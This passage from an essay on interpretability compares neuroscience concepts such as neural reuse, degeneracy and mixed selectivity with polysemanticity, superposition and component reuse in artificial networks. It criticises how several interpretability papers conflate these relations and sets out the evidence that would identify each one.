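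How the fusiform face area should be classified depends on the scale at which it is studied. Researchers first took this region to be specialised for faces, then found that it also responds to cars and birds. Anderson lists it among the regions whose "real" function is in dispute. If it performs one operation on all three, such as telling similar things apart, it is a case of reuse. If single neurons in it respond to both faces and cars for no common reason, it is closer to polysemanticity. If it contains separate groups of neurons for faces, cars and birds, it shows neither relation at the level of neurons. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from the activity of the region as a whole.

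Dehaene's theory of neuronal recycling is the other common precedent. Anderson describes his own theory as evolutionary and Dehaene's as developmental. The standard example of recycling is reading, which people invented too recently for evolution to have produced a region for it. On this theory, learning to read repurposes part of the visual cortex that would otherwise recognise things such as objects and faces. Here too, a patch of cortex gains the new use, not a neuron.

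Both theories are about history, whereas component reuse is about what a network does at one time. If reading displaced the earlier function of a patch of cortex, the patch would have had two uses over its lifetime but only one now. A circuit is a precedent for component reuse only if it keeps its old use and does the same thing in that use as in the new one.

### What a patient who keeps an ability can show

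Brain imaging researchers took up Edelman and Gally's idea of degeneracy after they had difficulty finding the regions that are both necessary and sufficient for a task. Price, Mummery and Moore (1999), in *Delineating Necessary and Sufficient Neural Systems with Functional Imaging Studies*, looked at judgements about which things are similar in meaning. Healthy people activate parts of the left temporal, parietal and frontal cortex when they make these judgements. Damage to the temporal and parietal regions impairs the ability, but a patient known as SW kept it after frontal damage. These results may suggest that the task needs the temporal and parietal regions but not the frontal one, but they do not establish this.

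That conclusion may be premature, because the frontal region might belong to a second system that could also do the job. *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* (Price and Friston, 2002) explains why neither of the usual methods would reveal this. A scan of a healthy person may show both systems active without showing that either alone would be enough. A patient who has lost one system may perform normally by using the other, giving no sign that the lost system mattered.

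A surviving ability can still be part of the evidence for degeneracy, but the argument needs several patients:

1. Healthy people activate regions A and B during a task.
2. A patient without A can do the task, so some system without A is enough.
3. A patient without B can do it, so some system without B is enough.
4. A patient without either can't do it, so what remains of the brain is not enough without A or B.

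The second step alone doesn't show that region A ever helps, because A might be active without contributing anything, as a person's hands may move while they talk on the phone.

*Modules and brain mapping* puts the contrast in terms of probability. Suppose that an injury damages region A with probability p₁ and region B with probability p₂, independently of each other. If the task needs both regions, the probability of a deficit is

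1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If either region is enough, it is

p₁p₂

If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.2, the probabilities are 36% and 4%. A degenerate ability is therefore rarely lost, so researchers who study only patients with deficits will seldom see evidence of degeneracy. Real injuries often damage neighbouring regions together, which makes double damage more common than the formula implies. If enough systems can each support a task, it might have no necessary region, and Friston and Price conclude that the original plan was misguided.

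As an example, Friston and Price describe a patient who had trouble reading and had damage to the left putamen (a structure deep in the brain), the left insula and the left parietal cortex. Two other patients, each with damage to only one of these regions, could still read. Friston and Price infer that there are two pathways for reading, one through the putamen and insula and one through the parietal cortex, and that either is enough.

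The three patients fit this account, but they also fit a single mechanism with spare capacity, like the ten added contributions in the earlier example. Telling the two apart would require a patient with slight damage to each pathway, which should prevent reading only if the pathways are separate, and such injuries are rare.

Differences between people are a further problem. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (Noppeney, Friston and Price, 2004) distinguishes two situations. One brain may have several systems for the same function, either all active or some latent, or each person may have just one system, but not everyone has the same one. The paper calls the second situation degeneracy over subjects. In artificial networks it is called solution diversity, and it gives no single brain a backup.

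The two patients who could still read might each have lost a pathway they had never used. If half of all readers relied on each pathway, there would be a one in four chance that both patients were unaffected. In a study of healthy readers, people with more activity in the left putamen had less in the parietal cortex, which could mean that everyone has both pathways and favours one, or that most people have only one. A larger group of patients would help distinguish these possibilities, because many patients with damage to a single pathway should have trouble reading if each person has only one, and almost none should if everyone has both.

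Noppeney, Penny and colleagues (2006), in *Identification of degenerate neuronal systems based on intersubject variability*, suggest looking for distinct clusters in how brain activity varies from person to person. Averaging over a group would hide such clusters and might produce a pattern that no individual has. But clusters would be evidence that different people use different systems, not necessarily that one person has two.

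*Multiple neural systems sustaining cognitive functions* distinguishes a second system that existed before the injury, and takes over at once, from one that develops afterwards as the brain reorganises. Only the first is evidence that the healthy brain was degenerate. The speed of a patient's recovery is an imperfect guide to which kind took over, because an existing system may need practice. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* (Sajid, Holmes and colleagues, 2021) models this possibility with a default system for repeating words and a rarely used alternative. It is easier to tell when the second system appeared in artificial networks. When a researcher ablates a head without further training, the other weights stay the same, so whatever takes over must already have been there.

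### Two ways to drive a crab's stomach

The clearest precedent for degeneracy comes from a much smaller system, the crab's stomatogastric ganglion. This cluster of neurons produces the rhythm of the teeth that chew food inside the crab's stomach. A researcher can start this rhythm by stimulating a neuron called MCN1 or by bathing the ganglion in a peptide called CabPK. The two methods engage different cellular and synaptic mechanisms but produce very similar rhythms.

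Powell and colleagues (2021) tested whether the two versions of the circuit would also respond alike to disturbances from a hormone, CCAP, and a sensory neuron, GPR. CCAP made the two rhythms differ, even though it activates the same ionic current in the same neuron in both versions. GPR acts through different synapses in the two versions, but the rhythms responded to it in much the same way. Paclet and Duprat cite the experiment as a direct demonstration of degeneracy, since interchangeable copies would have responded alike to both disturbances.

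This example avoids the main problems with the patients. Both mechanisms exist in one nervous system, and each produces the rhythm when the other's trigger is absent. But they are not separate sets of neurons. The preprint *Degenerate circuits use distinct mechanisms to respond similarly to the same perturbation* describes them as different configurations of one underlying circuit. They count as two circuits by the connections in use, but perhaps only one by the neurons involved. Destroying a neuron that both configurations need would stop the chewing in either case. Some neuroscientists measure degeneracy by counting the sufficient systems that share no parts, and the crab's two configurations might not qualify on that measure.

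The same ganglion also produces the pyloric rhythm, which researchers often describe as degenerate in a different sense. Paclet and Duprat recount a 2004 study that screened 20 million versions of a model of the pyloric circuit. Versions whose synaptic strengths differed by up to a factor of 100 produced the same rhythm. Powell and colleagues point out that the circuit stays the same and only its settings vary. The finding is therefore closer to parameter degeneracy, and does not show whether one animal has two circuits for the rhythm.

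Neurons have many types of ion channel, which let electric charge in and out, and different combinations can produce the same activity. This could be degeneracy among one cell's parts, if the cell has two types of channel that can each compensate for the loss of the other, or another difference between individuals, if two people's neurons behave alike with different mixtures of channels. Stöber and colleagues use the idea to explain why healthy people can carry mutations in genes associated with epilepsy, but a list of one person's mutations doesn't show which channels, if any, are compensating.

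### Mixed selectivity

In neuroscience, a neuron has mixed selectivity when its response depends on a combination of task variables, such as which picture a monkey has seen and what it now has to do. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond this way. Mixed selectivity is the closest candidate precedent for polysemanticity, because a neuron that reflects several variables seems much like one that responds to several features.

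The best-known study is by Rigotti and colleagues, who analysed prefrontal activity in monkeys during a memory task in 2013. Their central measure is the dimension of the neurons' activity, which is roughly the number of coordinates one needs to locate the population's responses to all the conditions of the task. A small example shows what raises it. Suppose that a task has two variables, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and consider four possible neurons:

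| a | b | Neuron 1: a | Neuron 2: b | Neuron 3: a + b | Neuron 4: a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 are pure, because each reflects one variable. Their responses to the four conditions form the corners of a square. Neuron 3 mixes the variables linearly and adds no dimension, since its activity is the sum of the first two neurons' activity. Neuron 4 mixes the variables nonlinearly, which lifts one corner of the square out of the plane, so the responses span three dimensions.

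The extra dimension matters to any later neuron that takes a weighted sum of the population's activity and applies a threshold. There are 16 ways to divide four conditions into "yes" and "no". With the first three neurons as input, the later neuron can compute 14 of them. It can't compute whether exactly one of the variables is 1, or the reverse, because no straight line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. With neuron 4 it can compute all 16. Neuron 1 plus neuron 2 minus twice neuron 4 gives whether exactly one variable is 1.

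*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of possible classifications grows exponentially with the dimension. Rigotti and colleagues estimated that prefrontal activity had the highest dimension the task allowed, while a simulated population of pure neurons with the same amount of noise fell short. But Shi and colleagues note that the recorded neurons reached the maximum only after the researchers enlarged the population by resampling.

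Mixed selectivity differs from polysemanticity in what the neuron responds to. A polysemantic neuron might fire for cat faces and also for the fronts of cars. Neuron 4 fires only when both variables are 1, so one could say it has a single feature, the combination. Neuron 3, the linear mixture, is a better match for polysemanticity because it responds to either variable alone. But *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that linear mixtures are rare in recordings and lack the advantages claimed for nonlinear ones. Whether a and b are unrelated also depends on the experiment, because a task that requires the monkey to use both gives them at least one connection.

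Nonlinear mixing and superposition have opposite proposed benefits. In the table, nonlinear mixing represents two variables in three dimensions, so that a simple readout can compute more functions of them. In the pentagon from the toy models of superposition, five features share two dimensions, so that a narrow layer can represent more features. Superposition also needs features that are usually absent, whereas every task variable has a value on every trial.

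Mixing can make it harder to recover the original variables. Orhan and Ma studied this cost in 2015, using neurons that respond to a weighted average of two stimuli. A simplified version with two neurons shows the problem. Let r₁ = 0.8x + 0.2y and r₂ = 0.2x + 0.8y, each with some independent noise. One can recover x as

(0.8r₁ − 0.2r₂)/0.6

but the noise in the result has 1.9 times the variance of the noise in one neuron. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is 13 times as large. According to Shi and colleagues, Orhan and Ma found in their own numerical comparisons that mixing reduced accuracy more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses or doubling their variability relative to the mean.

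This is compatible with *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, which credits mixed selectivity with letting a population encode several variables with little interference. That claim is about nonlinear mixing that spreads activity over more dimensions, while Orhan and Ma studied averaging. They suggest that averaging might still suit a task that needs some function of the two stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves.

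Shi and colleagues point out that their result is not an argument against superposition either. It covers only linear estimators and estimators with no systematic error. The toy models of superposition rely on a ReLU with a negative bias, which is nonlinear and introduces systematic error.

One closer parallel concerns causes. Models had suggested that mixed selectivity could arise when neurons receive fixed, random connections, much as polysemantic neurons can arise from random starting weights. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that simple models of this kind only partly explain prefrontal recordings. Mixing also varies by brain region. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found more neurons with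 nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex of macaques than in the parietal cortex, partly because more prefrontal cells became selective during a trial.

### How the precedents sort

| Finding | Scale | Nearest relation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of many kinds activate one region | Cortical regions | Component reuse | Evidence of the same operation in each task |
| Reading survives damage to one pathway | Pathways between regions | Degeneracy | Evidence that one person has both pathways |
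| Two mechanisms drive one chewing rhythm | A small circuit | Degeneracy | Separate sets of neurons |
| Many settings give one pyloric rhythm | Strengths of connections | Parameter degeneracy | A second circuit |
| Different people use different systems | Whole brains | Solution diversity | Several systems in one brain |
| Prefrontal neurons combine task variables | Single neurons | Mixed selectivity | Unrelated features |

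The claim that brain precedents mostly concern reuse and degeneracy is therefore true of the theories, but several of the findings support a weaker relation than the theory needs. Researchers find polysemanticity in single neurons of artificial networks, but the only finding in the table from single neurons in a mammal, mixed selectivity, is the poorest match.

Neurons in the brain may be polysemantic despite the shortage of precedents for polysemanticity. Olah and colleagues could search through as many images as they liked, and they found a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. But an experiment that varies only a few task variables can reveal only mixtures of those variables.

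### Degeneracy with reuse built in

Some biologists define degeneracy in a way that includes a form of reuse. Whitacre (2009), in *Degeneracy*, requires that components have more than one function, and that they can replace one another under some conditions but do different things under others. In one of his examples, the proteins produced by a family of yeast adhesion genes usually have separate roles, but can perform each other's roles when the cell changes how much of them it makes.

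Whitacre argues that degenerate systems are so robust because the overlap makes spare capacity for one job available to another. Suppose that six workers have to cover three jobs, A, B and C. In a redundant team, two workers can do only A, two only B and two only C. In a degenerate team, two can do A or B, two can do B or C, and two can do C or A. If demand shifts so that A needs four workers and the other jobs need one each, the redundant team is two short. The degenerate team can cope because the four workers who can do A all switch to it and the other two split B and C. In an earlier simulation of genes and proteins, he found that replacing redundant proteins with degenerate ones made the system better at evolving new traits without making it less robust, although the total of the proteins' functions stayed the same.

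Whether this definition includes reuse depends on what "function" means. In a version of the toy network where P and Q serve only to complete "Nobel Peace", they can still behave differently, because P copies from the text while Q relies on memory. If any difference in output counts as a different function, the network meets Whitacre's definition, and his requirement excludes only identical copies. But if a function has to be a useful task, P and Q have only one function, the same one, and the network isn't degenerate in his sense even though it has two different circuits for one behaviour.

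The jobs in the example are useful tasks, and the team is flexible only because each worker has two of them. A network with backup circuits therefore may not have this kind of robustness, since backups that serve only one task can't provide capacity for another. Having several functions also isn't enough for component reuse in the strict sense, because a worker may need quite different skills for jobs A and B.

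Reuse and degeneracy can occur together, as they do in the crab's stomach, though neither is part of the other's definition. White and Nusbaum (2011), in *The Same Core Rhythm Generator Underlies Different Rhythmic Motor Patterns*, found that one group of neurons generates the rhythm for different patterns of movement, which is reuse. Powell and colleagues compared two mechanisms that produce a similar pattern in different ways, an example of degeneracy.

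### Can copies explain why abilities disappear separately?

The oldest objection to reuse is based on patients with brain damage. Some lose one ability and keep another, while others show the reverse, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. If the two abilities shared a circuit, we would expect damage to that circuit to impair both. Anderson replies that such clean deficits are unusual, since even famous patients often have several impairments. He also cites work showing that damage to a network without modules can produce double dissociations.

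John Zerilli takes the dissociations more seriously. In *Neural Redundancy and Its Relation to Neural Reuse* (2022), he argues that they don't require traditional modules, because the brain may contain several copies of a circuit that it reuses. An injury can then destroy one copy and leave another intact, so a person loses one ability but keeps another.

This works only if the copies serve different tasks. Suppose there are two copies of a circuit and two tasks, speech and gesture. If both copies serve both tasks, losing one should impair neither task, or both slightly. If one copy serves speech and the other gesture, losing the first impairs only speech. But then neither copy serves more than one task, so there is no component reuse, just as there was none between the two adders that Csordás and colleagues found.

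One could reply that the brain reuses the circuit's design, with separate copies for speech and gesture. This is a coherent claim about how brains evolve or develop, and it would fit Anderson's imaging data, because a region containing both copies would be active during both tasks. But it is different from the claim that one mechanism does the same work in both tasks. If the copies are separate, activity in the same region is also poor evidence of shared neurons.

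Reuse can be compatible with dissociations even without copies, because two tasks can share most of their parts and still each have a few of their own. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the indirect-object task and Colored Objects share most of their heads, but only the first relies on the inhibition heads and only the second on the content gatherers. If removing each of these groups impaired only the task that relies on it, the result would be a double dissociation despite the reuse.

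Dissociations can appear even when two tasks normally share every part, if the tasks have different backups. Suppose speech and gesture both use circuits A and B, but speech has a substitute for A and gesture has a substitute for B. Damage to A then impairs only gesture, and damage to B impairs only speech. A researcher might conclude that A is the gesture circuit and B is the speech circuit, although in a healthy brain both circuits serve both tasks. This explanation combines reuse with degeneracy, and the substitutes need not be identical to the circuits they replace.

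Lesions alone cannot distinguish Zerilli's explanation from these alternatives. Zerilli's explanation predicts that the circuit behind the surviving ability performs the same operation as the one the injury destroyed, while explanations based on task-specific parts or different backups do not. To test this prediction, researchers would have to record what both circuits compute before any damage, at a scale fine enough to separate two copies in the same region.

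## How interpretability writing runs the relations together, and what errors follow

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* describes superposition as "related to, but not the same as polysemanticity". A footnote in the same paper, however, conflates polysemanticity with "mixed selectivity", which it gives as the neuroscientists' name for the same thing. A slip like this need not affect a paper's results, but a reader who takes it literally can draw false conclusions about what the parts of a network do.

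### An observation and its cause

AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, says that polysemantic neurons "seem to result from" superposition. The hedge is justified because, as a footnote explains, the random weights at the start of training can also produce such neurons.

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) are less careful to separate polysemanticity from reuse in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*. In their review of earlier work, they call the emergence of polysemantic neurons "a consequence of this superposition". Under the same heading, they write that a neuron can serve different functions depending on the context, and that even specialised neurons "can contribute to multiple cognitive processes". But a neuron might do the same thing in each of those processes. That would be reuse, which superposition would not explain. The review is background to their own proposal, which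 treats each neuron as a combination of categories from the previous layer.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives polysemanticity a single cause, but a different one. It cites neurons in an image classifier that respond to both lipstick and wild boars, or to both hedge mazes and small terriers, and attributes this to "a basic aspect of linear algebra", that the same vectors have different coordinates in different bases.

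Rotating the features can make neurons polysemantic, but the choice of coordinates affects what a network with a ReLU computes. For example, the ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate (3, −1) by 90° to get (1, 3), the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (3, −1). Linear algebra alone therefore can't explain why one neuron responds to both lipstick and boars.

Other authors distinguish polysemanticity, which is observed, from superposition, which can cause it. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) calls polysemanticity "related to, but distinct from" superposition, and warns that judgements of polysemanticity depend on the inputs and on how finely one divides meanings. Shi and colleagues note that superposition can make neurons polysemantic but "the converse does not follow".

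Mixed selectivity is also a separate matter. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists "Mixed selectivity / Polysemanticity" as one topic that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers share. But it also mentions that neuroscientists usually assume that a few underlying factors drive many neurons, whereas researchers who use sparse autoencoders look for more features than there are neurons.

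### Heads with several functions

The terms are harder to apply to attention heads, because researchers usually describe a head by what it does, not by what it responds to. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) calls units polysemantic if they seem to "represent multiple unrelated concepts or perform different functions depending on the input". Here "functions" could mean operations or tasks. If it means operations, a head with several unrelated functions is polysemantic in much the same way as a neuron that responds to cats and cars. If it means tasks, a head that copies words in ten tasks has ten functions but performs only one operation, so the right term is reuse.

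*Successor Heads* (2023) correctly describes as polysemantic a head that can produce both the next item in a sequence, such as "second" after "first", and acronyms. The paper calls this "the cleanest example of polysemantic behavior identified so far in an LLM". It describes succession and acronyms as different tasks, but the label fits because they are different operations. A head that only produced the next item in lists of ordinals and lists of months would serve two tasks without being polysemantic.

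*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Janiak and colleagues that one head in a four-layer transformer serves several functions, depending on the context. It treats this as superposition in attention, and infers that if heads exhibit superposition, ablating one will disrupt several unrelated functions. That conclusion follows from the head having several functions, whether or not there is any superposition. Superposition could even soften the effect, because if the network spreads each function over several heads, removing one head may weaken many functions without destroying any.

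Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) state the distinction explicitly in *HeadVis*: "an attention head can be polysemantic without superposition". A head can write in many directions, so later components can distinguish its behaviours without information from other heads. An MLP neuron can only vary how much it writes along a single direction. Luger and colleagues conclude that a polysemantic neuron needs other neurons to disambiguate it, and that this is superposition by definition. That conclusion is too strong, because two features that are perpendicular to each other but rotated relative to the neurons' directions also take two neurons to distinguish, and they are not in superposition.

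### Degenerate weights, circuits and search results

Bushnaq and colleagues define degeneracy in the weights clearly, but their introduction could easily lead a reader to treat three different phenomena as one. They open with two obstacles to interpretability: neurons fire on many unrelated inputs, and apparent circuits often lack "a single clear functionality". They then suggest that a central problem is degeneracy in the weights. However, a network with no spare freedom in its weights could still contain a neuron that responds to cats and cars, or a head that serves ten tasks.

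Bayat Makou and colleagues bring even more ideas together in one paragraph on why repeated searches find different circuits. They mention compensatory pathways, the many weight settings that give the same function, and "a form of circuit degeneracy analogous to degeneracy in biological systems". Compensatory pathways could be degenerate in the biological sense, because they are different structures in one network that can do the same job, but alternative weight settings are not, because a network has only one of them at a time.

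The biological analogy also fits poorly with Bayat Makou and colleagues' own conclusion that the circuits share one mechanism. Degeneracy in biology is a property of the organism, whether or not anyone studies it, whereas the number of circuits depends on the search if they are only different samples of one mechanism. The same paragraph of their paper makes a better comparison, to what the evolutionary biologists Gould and Lewontin called spandrels, traits that arise as by-products of something else. They think the connections specific to rare or common words are by-products of how the circuits were extracted. This comparison is also imperfect, because a biological spandrel is a by-product of how the organism evolved, not of how biologists examine it.

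### "The autoencoder has separated the features, so each part has one task"

This inference is based on the assumption that neurons take part in several tasks because they mix several features. A sparse autoencoder gives each feature its own entry, so if the assumption were right, each entry should take part in only one task. The mistake is to treat component reuse as a symptom of polysemanticity.

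AISafety.info gives the example of a single weight connecting two neurons that each encode five features, so that the weight governs 25 possible connections between features. A perfect autoencoder would let a researcher study these connections separately, but any one of them could still be used in many tasks. For instance, a feature for "this word has appeared before" could help GPT-2 Medium finish sentences about Anna and Tom and also answer questions about coloured objects.

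The same article describes SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a 2024 technique that uses autoencoders to find the computations in a small language model. According to the article, researchers can then split each computation into "its own network" of monosemantic neurons. Two of these networks can contain the same feature, though the phrase "its own network" may suggest that they have nothing in common. A researcher who trims a feature to change one behaviour may therefore damage every other behaviour that relies on it.

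Autoencoders can also make one operation look like many. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the type "this word is next by induction". One predicts "board" after "black" if "blackboard" has appeared earlier in the text. An induction head can carry out the same operation for all these words. Luger and colleagues note that autoencoders and similar methods split such operations across many features, although we might understand each operation better as a single behaviour.

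To find out which tasks a feature serves, a researcher has to ablate it in several tasks, just as with a neuron or a head.

### "This unit is active in two tasks, so it represents two unrelated things"

To conclude that a unit is polysemantic because it matters in two unrelated tasks, we also need to show that it does something different in each. A unit that does the same thing in both is a case of reuse, and it is an error to call it polysemantic on this evidence.

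Two heads that Luger and colleagues examined in Claude 3.5 Haiku show why the extra premise matters. Earlier work had found that one of them, the answer selection head, picks out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. But none of its strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It also helped to classify the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue between two speakers. In every example they analysed, it copied something that the model had marked as relevant.

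The features that mark content as relevant differ between these tasks and are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. But the weights that determine where the head attends map them close together, so the head appears to treat them alike. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one behaviour. They are not fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and can't yet describe the behaviour precisely enough to test it.

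The other head, which comes from a study of how the model keeps track of line width, is probably polysemantic. In that study, it attends from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the two pieces into which the model splits a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. Its activations form three separate clusters, and, judged by its weights, the features most similar to a given year feature are all about years. This suggests that connecting the pieces of years is a separate behaviour from connecting the pieces of words.

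Both heads are active in several kinds of text, so counting tasks would not distinguish them.

A similar problem affects Kissane and colleagues' estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small "have multiple unrelated roles". They trained autoencoders on the combined output of all the heads in a layer, and then calculated how much of each feature came from each head:

share of feature i from head k = ‖d_ik‖ / (‖d_i1‖ + … + ‖d_iH‖)

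where d_ik is the part of the feature's direction that belongs to head k, ‖d_ik‖ is its length, and H is the number of heads. For each head they took the ten features with the largest shares and inspected them by hand. If the ten features for the answer selection head included a multiple-choice answer, a sentiment label and a speaker's name, they might well look unrelated, even if the head did the same thing with all of them. The estimate could therefore be too high. It could also be too low, because a head may have further roles that do not appear among its top ten features.

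### "Ablating this part changes nothing, so it plays no role"

This argument holds only if removing a part with a role always changes the output, which is false when there is degeneracy. In the toy network with parts P, Q and R, P copies the missing word in task 1 whenever it is intact, but the network can still do task 1 without P because Q can also complete "Nobel Peace".

The same mistake can hide reuse. P copies a word in both tasks, but ablating P alone affects only task 2, so a researcher would list one task for P and conclude that the network doesn't reuse it. If the researcher ablated Q first, ablating P would stop both tasks.

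The result of an automated search can even depend on the order in which it removes connections. ACDC, the method that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, repeatedly removes the connections with the smallest measured effect. If it drops Q's connections first when it searches for the task 1 circuit, it must keep P's, and the circuits for the two tasks share P. If it drops P's first, it keeps Q's, and the circuits share nothing even though the network still reuses P.

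Degeneracy can also distort measurements of overlap. Suppose two tasks each use twelve heads and have ten in common. The intersection over union (IoU) is 10/14, or 71%. Now suppose five of the shared heads have backups in the second task but not in the first. Ablating one head at a time would find all twelve heads for the first task but only seven for the second, five of them shared. The measured IoU would be 5/14, or 36%, although the network uses the same ten heads in both tasks.

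Sometimes the part really plays no role, as with R in task 1. Single ablations can't distinguish R from P there, but denoising can, because restoring P recovers performance on the task and restoring R does not.

A backup head is a borderline case. It plays no role in a behaviour until another head fails, but a researcher who wants to remove the behaviour still needs to find it.

### "Brains reuse their circuits, so polysemantic neurons are to be expected"

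The evidence for reuse in the brain mostly concerns whole regions. To infer from it that neurons in an artificial network are polysemantic, one has to assume that if a region is reused, its neurons are too, and that a neuron with several uses responds to unrelated features. The first assumption fails if a region has separate groups of neurons for different tasks. The second fails if a neuron detects the same thing in each task, such as the order of events in a sequence.

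Pichat and colleagues report a parallel between superposition and plasticity in the human brain, and take it as a sign that superposition is a general principle of organisation. But plasticity is the brain's ability to change with experience. Superposition is an arrangement of features in a layer at one time, so a network can have it even when its weights are fixed. Evidence that the brain rewires itself is therefore not evidence that it stores features in overlapping directions.

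Recordings of single neurons that respond to unrelated stimuli would be a relevant precedent. For polysemantic neurons in the brain, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* cites work on the visual cortex, which is at least a suitable place to look for such recordings. Even a clear biological example would show only that such neurons are possible. Predicting them in an artificial network also requires a reason to think that the same cause, such as a shortage of neurons or an accident of the starting weights, operates there.

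### When one loose word is enough

The definitions of the three relations don't guarantee that they occur together, even if they tend to. The answer selection head, for example, seems to be reused without being polysemantic. Using "polysemantic" for any part without a single job may be convenient, but it obscures this distinction.

Using the word loosely is harmless when the conclusion would be true whichever relation was present. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises researchers who choose a set of tasks, find the important heads by ablation or circuit discovery, and name the heads after the tasks. One reason it gives is the "polysemy" of attention heads. The criticism holds whether a head performs several unrelated operations or one operation in many tasks, because a name taken from one task would be too narrow.

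Anyone proposing an explanation or a remedy has to distinguish the three relations. Widening a layer may reduce superposition, but it creates no training pressure to duplicate a circuit that already works for two tasks. Removing a circuit may stop a behaviour that only that circuit produces, but a degenerate behaviour would continue because other circuits can produce it. To check a claim, a writer can replace the loose word with each of the specific terms in turn. If any replacement makes the claim false or doubtful, the claim needs a specific term.

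Each relation also calls for a different observation:

| Relation | Observation that identifies it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity | The unit responds to several features across a wide range of inputs, and no common property accounts for the responses | The unit matters in several tasks |
| Superposition | One can recover more features from the layer than it has dimensions | The layer's neurons are polysemantic |
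| Component reuse | The part performs the same operation in each task, so moving its result from one task to another changes the answer as predicted | The circuits for the tasks overlap |
| Degeneracy | Either of two different circuits is enough without the other, and breaking one necessary link in each stops the behaviour | Repeated searches find different circuits |

Examples from ordinary text may not be enough to establish what a unit responds to. Such examples suggested that the line width head connects the two pieces of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

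Showing that two circuits are not copies of each other can also require inputs from outside the original task. GPT-2 Small has several induction heads that looked redundant. Kissane and colleagues found that some of them mainly continue a pattern when a long stretch of text matches an earlier one, while others generally need only a short match, so the two groups are not interchangeable copies. Testing whether these heads belong to circuits that are each enough for the same behaviour requires ablating the circuits separately and together.
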